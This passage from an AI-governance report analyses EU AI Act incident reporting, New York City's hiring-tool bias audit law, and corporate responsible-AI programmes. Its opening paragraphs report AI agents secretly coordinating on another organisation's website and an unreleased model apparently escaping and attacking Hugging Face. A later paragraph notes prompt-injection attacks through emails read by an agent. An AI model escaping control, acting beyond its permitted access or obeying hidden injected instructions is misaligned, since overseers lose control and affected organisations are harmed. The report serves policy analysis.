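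The date matters because Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But the agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage, so neither deadline clearly applies. A developer could follow the code and have no fixed deadline for reporting that its agents had been secretly coordinating on somebody else's website, even though regulators would want to know.

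A larger dispute concerns AI models before their release. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI has said that an unreleased internal model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

The Commission has two possible replies. First, people familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, and the code treats testing as part of a model's whole life, including before release. Second, the exemption excludes testing in "real world conditions". It would be odd if a company lost the exemption for deliberately testing an agent on the internet but kept it when the agent got there by accident. Still, a court might well decide that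 an escape is not a test, in which case the law would not apply to some of the most capable models until their developers chose to sell them.

### What changed, and what the law can take credit for

The clearest change is in the summaries of training data. An earlier check found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. All three had published at least one by the first week of enforcement. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly because it considers them versions of the same model.

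The lab graded most of the summaries poorly, typically giving them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Under the official template, developers should name the main websites their software collected data from, but none did. The template is partly to blame for the summaries' vagueness. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes it for accepting broad ranges for the size and make-up of the data, where the group had proposed exact figures.

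The code had little to do with these summaries, because the AI Act itself requires companies to publish them. xAI published one even though it had rejected the code's transparency and copyright chapters. Companies more likely acted because enforcement was approaching. The duty had applied for a year by then, and several large companies had waited until late to comply.

Evidence of safer models is harder to find. OpenAI's incident report shows that at least one developer used the reporting system, and a Commission spokesman stressed that such reports must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. But outsiders have not seen those measures. OpenAI reportedly cited its own standards, not the code, when it explained why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies send their reports on each model to the AI Office. These would show whether a test result led to a new safeguard or a delay, but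 companies publish summaries only where this is necessary to deal with the risk.

The AI Office may not be able to tell whether what developers declare about their models is accurate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who point out that the most demanding duties depend on these declarations. They want the EU to check them, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored. The Office has had the power to do this since August, but it has not announced an evaluation of any model.

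## New York City: a compulsory bias audit for hiring software

New York City requires by law the kind of outside test that Singapore's companies volunteered for. Under Local Law 144, which took full effect in July 2023, an employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants must have an outside auditor check it for race and sex bias every year and publish the results. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

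Employers have published more than a hundred of these audits. But they largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, the city has rarely checked, and there is no good evidence that hiring software has become less biased.

### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to help decide whom to hire or promote. It covers software for screening applicants, but not for finding people who haven't applied. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote the rules and enforces them, limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's opinion. While DCWP was drafting the rules, the research institute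 Data & Society warned in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the definition was too narrow.

An employer with covered software has three duties, which DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains:

- *Audit.* An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the software's vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop the tool. DCWP does not approve auditors.
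- *Publication.* The employer posts a summary online with each group's results, the source of the data, and the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown.
- *Notice.* The employer tells applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualities the tool assesses. It must explain how to ask for an accommodation, for example for a disability, but it needn't offer everyone a human alternative.

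Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. But Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement.

The law sets no limit on bias, so an employer can publish a result showing severe bias and keep using the tool, though it risks a claim under other laws against discrimination. Of the six links between a principle and deployed behaviour, the law requires the test and the finding but leaves the fix to the employer.

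### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. Suppose the invented bank opens a New York office and uses software to screen applicants for its call centre. The software passes 60 of 120 men (50%) and 34 of 80 women (42.5%). The impact ratio for women is 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85.

American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of a problem. The bank's ratio is above that, but the sample is small. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

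√(0.575 / 34 + 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.16,

which gives a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 1.16. The software might be much harder on women than on men, or slightly easier. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance, so the auditor can publish 0.85 without the interval.

Missing data can matter just as much. Suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women the software rejected, it passed 34 of 100 women, and the ratio falls to 0.68. If all 20 were women it passed, the ratio rises to 1.08. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did this calculation for published audits and found that 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8 in the worst case. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

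Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a pass or fail. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cut-off. Suppose the bank scores 100 men and 100 women, and 53 of the men and 47 of the women are above the median. The official ratio is 47 / 53, or 0.89. If the bank interviews only the top 20, and 13 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 7 / 13, or 0.54. An audit could report only the 0.89 and still comply with the rules.

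### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright and colleagues trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits and notices as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students searched for material from 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that only applicants receive. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask whether the students had missed any audits or notices.

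They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had published an audit and 12 (4%) had published a notice.

The 95% of employers without a public audit didn't necessarily all break the law. Some may not use such software at all, or may have decided that the rules don't cover theirs. Others may never have heard of the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

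The coverage rules make that answer hard to dispute. A bank that bases 40% of a hiring decision on the software's score, 30% on a CV and 30% on an interview needs an audit, but a bank that uses the same software and gives all three equal weight doesn't. An applicant with a low score is at nearly the same disadvantage at both banks, and has no way of knowing which weights each one uses. An employer can also change the weights, or how it describes them, much more easily than it can replace the software.

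### Why the published results looked good

In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Employers might have been using fair tools or withholding bad results. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall short of the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

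The law gives employers a reason to do this. A rejected applicant's lawyer can use a low ratio as evidence, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines.

Gerchick and colleagues gathered a larger set of 116 audits, published up to early November 2024, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is closer than it looks to the earlier finding that 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8, because a full audit can have 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If low ratios occurred at random at the earlier rate, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one. Small groups also produce low ratios by chance, because one or two applicants can change the figure a lot. Neither result is therefore an estimate of how many hiring tools are biased.

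Some audits could not have detected bias because the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. An employer with too little data from real applicants may use "test data", and DCWP set no requirements for that data. Other audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. Cen and Alur noted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

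### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

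The 17 possible breaches concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A single company may account for several of them. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out many of these bias audits, so it benefits when employers expect strict enforcement.

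The result looks worse for the city because of how DCWP chose the companies. It took all 32 from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that identified employers with public audits. These employers had made at least some effort to comply, and DCWP could not have caught an employer that published no audit.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find the others, but it had received none by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The city's information line, 311, was part of the reason. When the state's auditors made test calls to it, 75% never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. But even a perfect phone line would not have solved the problem, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved in the decision.

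DCWP had an arrangement with the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for help in evaluating tools but did not consistently use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026) in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because DCWP had hardly looked for non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year, ask for demonstrations of tools, and consult the technology office.

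However, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without them, or to fully investigate the potential breaches that the state's auditors had found. A process for finding breaches without complaints would probably have helped most, because only that would target employers that publish nothing and whose applicants don't know enough to complain.

### A more active agency in 2026

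Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become DCWP's commissioner. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools. In October, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

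More staff would address DCWP's complaint about resources, but there is little sign of change for hiring tools so far. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025, and no fine has become public since. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithms and automated hiring tools affect employees. The study could be useful if its researchers can get data that employers don't publish.

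Cunningham and Witt describe two states that have chosen different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use AI. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices but not bias audits. Its law allows courts to consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to find and fix problems. In New York City, an employer that publishes an honest audit with a bad result mostly creates evidence against itself.

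### Who could have closed the gaps

New York had nearly all the organisations that a shared arrangement needs. The city had an enforcement agency, DCWP, and a technology office, and the state reviewed DCWP's enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues counted eleven auditing firms. Researchers at universities and the ACLU spent hundreds of hours finding and archiving audits, and DCWP used their work to choose which companies to review.

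Nobody established which employers used covered software. Bias auditors see only the employers that hire them, and academics can search employers' websites but can't compel employers to answer questions. DCWP was in the best position to ask because its commissioner can issue subpoenas. Wright and colleagues understood the law to give DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

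Another gap is that the law puts its duties on employers, although most of them rent their hiring software and only the vendor can retrain the model. An employer's auditor may also be unable to see the training data that would help explain a low impact ratio.

The city could close the first gap by requiring larger employers to declare whether they use software to score or reject applicants, and to explain why if they consider it exempt. DCWP could then check a sample of the exemptions. Some employers would give false answers, but a false declaration is much easier to prosecute than a missing web page. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers submit every audit to a central public collection and keep the old ones available. That would save researchers most of those hundreds of hours and stop employers from quietly replacing a bad result.

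### Whether hiring tools became less biased

The published audits can't show whether bias fell. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, but found 2024 follow-ups for only 13. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the first, and others mixed old data with new. Without version numbers, readers often couldn't tell whether the software had changed. If the bank's ratio for women rose from 0.76 to 0.84, the vendor might have improved the model, or the bank might have attracted better-qualified women that year.

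The law's clearest effect on deployed systems is that some employers stopped using them. Columbia News Service reported that the law had led some New York employers to avoid these tools, even without enforcement, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used them for jobs in the city. Whether this helps applicants depends on whether the people who now read their applications are less biased than the software, and employers don't have to audit those people.

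## Responsible AI work inside companies

New York City can make an employer publish an audit with bad results for software it uses, but only the company that built the software can fix it. Most work on responsible AI happens inside companies, where outsiders rarely see it, so researchers mostly study it by asking the people who do it.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review from August 2026, covers 161 studies. Companies have become better organised since 2019, with more specialist staff and more routine testing. But the people who do responsible AI work still lack time and authority, and there is very little evidence about whether their work changes products. Only two of the studies reported controlled experiments.

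### What the 161 studies are

The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies published by August 2025 of people who work on AI in industry. Interviews were the most common method (106 papers, with 27 participants on average), followed by surveys (28) and workshops (26). Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them about it.

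Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine have written papers that qualified for the review. They know the field well, but they are partly summarising their own work. Some of their descriptive statistics also need correcting. They put the share of papers with American participants at about 80% in one place and 38% in another. They give a standard deviation of 25.79 for the interview sample sizes, which is impossible if, as they state, the samples ranged from 12 to 55 people. The standard deviation could hardly exceed half the range, or 21.5. None of this affects the main findings, which come from reading the papers.

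The evidence is narrow because only nine papers included participants from Asia, and most of the papers covered older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI. Findings from a team that built a credit-scoring model in 2021 may not apply to a team that releases an AI agent in 2026.

### What has improved

Early studies found that developers mostly improvised their fairness testing. They came across biases by chance or raised them in "water cooler conversations", and many had never tested for bias. Since 2023, researchers have found teams with regular procedures, staff whose performance targets include documenting evaluations, and developers who routinely use free software such as Microsoft's Fairlearn to compare a model's results across groups.

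This trend may partly come from a change in who gets interviewed. Companies now employ more specialists in responsible AI, who are likely to describe a more organised process than the general developers whom researchers interviewed in 2019. One study in the review largely avoids this problem because Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, although the group was small and they were describing their impressions.

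Jacques Bughin's 2024 survey is much larger, with more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. They broadly agreed that their companies had responsible AI policies. But companies struggled to apply the guidelines that big technology firms publish, because the guidelines did not match the stages of building an AI system. The finding about these difficulties is more believable, since executives have an obvious reason to report that a policy exists and little reason to exaggerate their problems.

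### What still gets in the way

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies put building and releasing AI ahead of this work. More than 120 also report that the people responsible for it lack expertise or training, and more than 100 that the available tools and guidelines are too general. These figures count papers, not companies, so they don't measure how common each problem is. Researchers were reporting the same complaints in 2025 as in 2019.

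The basic problem is incentives. A fairness test costs money now and may delay a launch, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and often falls on someone else. Managers resist when staff ask for more time, and staff usually have to work to the product team's schedule, so their tests stay superficial. They have more success when a customer asks for the work or a regulator might require it. In two of the studies, efforts to make models explainable gained support once customers demanded explanations. Expected laws can have a similar effect before anyone enforces them, because they give staff an argument that the legal department already understands.

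Even a well-funded responsible AI team can lack the authority to get its recommendations adopted. Some researchers have proposed internal review boards for algorithms, modelled on the committees that approve medical research. Such boards remain rare, and those that exist often have no clear power over a product.

Tools help less than their popularity suggests, because people misuse them. In a 2022 study of fairness software, some participants tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column that recorded each person's sex. To see why this fails, suppose the invented bank trains a model to screen loan applications and deletes that column. The model still knows who works part-time, and it rejects 50% of part-time workers and 20% of everyone else. If 40% of the women and 10% of the men work part-time, the model rejects

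0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32% of the women and

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23% of the men.

The difference is 9 percentage points, even though the model was not given anyone's sex. Deleting the sex column also makes the difference harder to find, because the bank needs that information to calculate it.

Individual enthusiasts used to do responsible AI work inside companies. Specialists now do it more often, but there are too few of them, and many studies link this shortage to burnout. Designers and programme managers often end up coordinating between engineers and lawyers without formal authority over either. Workers who label training data sometimes notice bias in their instructions and have no one to tell. Startups struggle most, because a company that may run out of money within the year has little to spare for a bias assessment.

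Interviews are a good way to learn how companies do responsible AI work, but they are poor evidence of how products behave. A developer can describe a fairness test honestly and in detail, and the product may still treat people badly because the test missed something or a later update undid the fix. The reviewers want researchers to stop cataloguing known problems and start testing solutions inside companies.

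### Microsoft's hub and spokes

Many large companies use a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office sets the rules and reviews the riskiest products, and named staff in each product team apply the rules day to day. Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, tried out an AI office, an ethics expert group and "Responsible AI Champions" in its teams, according to the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025).

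A corporate hub has a big advantage over the one India planned, because the hub, the testers and the engineers who can fix the product all answer to the same chief executive. No one needs a law to get access to the model or order a change. But the chief executive also wants to sell the product and can overrule the hub.

Microsoft has one of the best-documented programmes, though most of the documentation is its own. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes this division of labour:

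| Who | Main job |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer | Oversees the programme in quarterly meetings |
| Office of Responsible AI | Reviews sensitive uses and advises on new capabilities |
| Division leaders and "champions" in product groups | Help teams apply the rules |
| AI Red Team | Attacks new and high-impact products to find weaknesses |
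| Product teams | Identify risks, test for them and build the safeguards |

Microsoft's rules are in its Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributed to the latest version, which follows the four functions of the American framework from NIST. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, while others apply only in particular situations, such as when a product can act as an agent. For the first time, the Standard also covers AI applications that Microsoft buys from other companies and deploys.

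Microsoft requires a "Sensitive Use" review for any product that could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Teams must notify the Office of Responsible AI about such products, according to the company's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing. Microsoft also has a list of restricted uses, and its new rules for applications bought from others prohibit deployments in those categories.

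From July 2025 to June 2026 the office handled more than 450 sensitive cases, nearly a quarter of the 1,900 or so it has processed since 2019. Nearly 30% of that year's cases were systems built for particular customers, and about a tenth of those were in financial services, or roughly 13 cases like the invented bank's. Another process covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. No central office could study that many in depth, so employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then assigns the relevant requirements. This is a sensible way to handle the volume, but it depends on the product team answering correctly. Microsoft has added quality checks on the answers but does not report how often they find mistakes.

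### What the reviews changed

Microsoft describes several products in enough detail to show what its teams did:

- *MAI-Image-1*, which generates pictures. Testers tried the model without filters, then with them, and added further detectors for the failures that remained. They noticed that a harmless request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce children, and made the child-safety filter stricter, although it then blocked some acceptable pictures too.
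- *Copilot Cowork*, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings. It asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. It refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance.
- *Copilot Health*, which answers medical questions. The team worried that people would leave out important details, such as a long flight before the onset of calf pain, so the product asks follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians helped to evaluate it.

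The stricter child-safety filter is the best evidence here that an internal test changed a product, because Microsoft names the problem, the change and the drawback. Approval in Cowork and follow-up questions in Copilot Health are also safeguards, but a sensible team might have built them without a review. Cowork's approval step also has an exception for permission given in advance. A user who asks it to answer all their unread emails has given that permission, and one of those emails could contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Microsoft lists this kind of attack among Cowork's main risks, and the agent is supposed to flag suspicious content.

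The report gives almost no test results. For the next version of the image model, staff reviewed more than 2,000 pictures and found "a very small number" that might be harmful. Even if they had found none, the true rate could have been as high as 0.15% (at 95% confidence), or 1,500 harmful pictures per million. The actual count therefore matters a lot for a product with so many users.

Some of Microsoft's most useful information came from outsiders after release. In 2025 its security response centre received more than 11,000 reports, over 600 of which became full AI safety or security cases. In one case, outside researchers discovered that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and fixed the log. An internal review before release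 evidently missed the flaw, which is a good reason to make it easy for outsiders to report problems.

### What Microsoft refused, and who could tell

Microsoft gives no figure for how many of the 450 sensitive cases it refused, delayed or approved without changes. It said in 2023 that it had declined to build and deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, but a few examples can't show how often the office refuses a case. The office already sorts its cases by technology and industry, so it could probably sort them by outcome too. A yearly total would not reveal any customer's secrets.

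The number of reviews that led to a significant change would be even more useful than the refusal rate. A low refusal rate could mean that reviews are weak, but it could also mean that teams drop bad ideas early because they expect a refusal, or that the office prefers to fix products rather than block them.

Independent studies of other companies give some reason for doubt. Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite research in which ethics staff were often only partly connected to the main decisions, and some members of a development team were freer to criticise than others. A champion inside a product group could easily face both problems, since raising a concern might delay their colleagues' launch. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns, which may help, though an employee has to be quite worried before using it.

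The review of the 161 studies raises a broader concern, which it calls symbolic compliance. After the United States passed laws against discrimination, employers set up personnel departments and complaint procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of good faith even where the treatment of workers had not changed. The reviewers suspect that something similar is already happening with AI as companies set up more responsible AI offices. Most of the reviewers work for Microsoft, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the industry.

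Microsoft's programme also does not cover how the bank uses its products. Microsoft tells customers that they remain responsible for training users, setting policies and making sure someone reviews the AI's output. If the bank built its assistant on a Microsoft model, it would have to measure the Hindi error rate itself.

### What an ISO certificate attests

A company can pay an outside body to check whether it meets ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. Like their older standards for quality and information security, it sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work rather than for its products.

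To get a certificate, the bank would have to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, keep records, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. Auditors from a certification body would read the documents, interview staff and examine a sample of records. They would normally return every year and repeat the full audit after three years.

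The certificate would confirm that the bank had a working process at the time of the audit, but not that the assistant answers Hindi questions well. Like NIST's framework, the standard sets no maximum error rate, so the bank could document its reasons for accepting a 3-point difference and still pass.

Sampling also limits what audits can find. Suppose a company runs 200 AI systems and has never tested ten of them. Auditors who examine ten systems at random have a 59% chance of missing all the untested ones. Good auditors would improve the odds by concentrating on the riskiest systems, but they would have to rely partly on the company's own list of them.

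A company chooses which departments and products its certificate covers, and a customer who sees the logo on a website may assume that it covers them all. A bank buying an AI system should therefore ask whether the certificate includes that product, and ask separately for the product's test results.

The standard could still be useful. Many of the obstacles in the 161 studies are failures of management, such as tests that nobody has time to run and findings that nobody is responsible for acting on. A yearly visit from an auditor who asks to see the latest test and what the company did about the results could help with both. As with NIST's framework, finding out whether it does would require a study comparing similar companies, in this case those with and without certificates.

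### How many companies test their systems

The best recent figures come from American health insurers. Sixteen states used their legal powers to survey them, and 93 companies responded. Of these, 84% were using AI in their health insurance business, according to the *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. For individual policies, 12% were using or considering AI to help refuse advance approval for treatment.

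Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, sets out what they do to check it:

| Does the company… | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| test its models' results for bias? | 63 | 21 |
| test for drift, meaning that a model gets worse as conditions change? | 63 | 25 |
| audit its AI models? | 59 | 25 |
| keep records about unfair discrimination by its models? | 53 | 31 |
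| use statistics to infer characteristics such as race? | 32 | 52 |

According to the NAIC, nearly 92% of the insurers had adopted principles for AI, but only 75% of those that answered the question tested their results for bias. This is still a better record than one might expect from the interviews, perhaps because insurance is closely regulated and the survey concentrated on large companies.

In the table, 63 companies test for bias (first row) but only 32 infer characteristics such as race (last row), so at least 31 must test without doing so. Some may have asked their members directly, which is more accurate than inferring. Others may test only for differences by age or sex, which insurers usually know, and some may have answered "yes" after only a very limited check.

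The states promised not to use the answers to judge whether insurers were obeying the law, which gave insurers less reason to exaggerate. But an insurer could answer "yes" if it had tested one model out of fifty, and the yes-or-no questions in the table don't cover what the tests found or what the insurer did next.

Surveys of companies in general find much less activity. Trinity College Dublin (2026) reported that most organisations in Ireland had minimal oversight of their AI, and that large organisations were no further ahead than small ones in developing policies. The AI, Data & Analytics Network, a trade network, surveyed just over 200 professionals and found that 43% worked for organisations with an AI policy (*Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy*). The sample is too small and self-selected for that figure to be precise.

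The consulting firm Accenture and Stanford University surveyed 1,500 companies in 2025 and placed each in one of four stages of responsible AI maturity. The World Economic Forum emphasises that 81% were in the first two stages and fewer than 1% in the last. From 2024 to 2025 the share in the third stage rose from 14% to 19%, but the share in the first and least mature stage also rose, from 8% to 14%. The sample grew by half between the two surveys, so both changes may partly reflect which companies took part. Accenture sells advice on responsible AI, so it benefits if companies believe they need to improve a lot.

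### The missing experiments

To find out whether an internal practice works, a company would have to compare products with and without it. Such studies are very rare. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a controlled study, compares how well staff who don't specialise in responsible AI identify possible harms when they read memorable stories, ordinary stories or none. Two months later, the researchers asked participants whether they had discussed the subject with colleagues. A developer who notices more harms may well build a better product, but the study did not follow any products.

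Companies can run experiments on AI products in real use. In August 2024 Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran one with 647 randomly chosen customer service workers and 680,676 chats. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), workers in one group supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats, while the others kept handling all their chats themselves. The experiment was designed to measure the effect of introducing the agent, but it can't isolate the effect of supervision because no group used the agent unsupervised.

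Microsoft's marketing staff used A/B tests, which randomly assign customers to different versions, to improve an AI agent that answers questions about the company's products. Microsoft could use the same method to test whether a safeguard reduces harmful or wrong answers, and by how much.

For the bank, the cost would be modest. Suppose it wants to know whether having staff check the assistant's Hindi answers about loans would cut the error rate from 7% to 4%. It could assign conversations to the two arrangements at random and have someone mark the answers without knowing which group they came from. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, each group needs about

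(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 × 0.93 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.03² ≈ 900 conversations.

A large bank might collect 1,800 such conversations within days. It would need more conversations if it assigned staff, rather than conversations, to the groups, as Alibaba did, because answers checked by the same person tend to have similar faults.

The bank should not withhold a safeguard that it already knows prevents serious harm. It could instead introduce the safeguard one region at a time, in random order, and compare the regions that have it with those that don't have it yet. Every customer would eventually get the protection. Microsoft also introduced Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health gradually.
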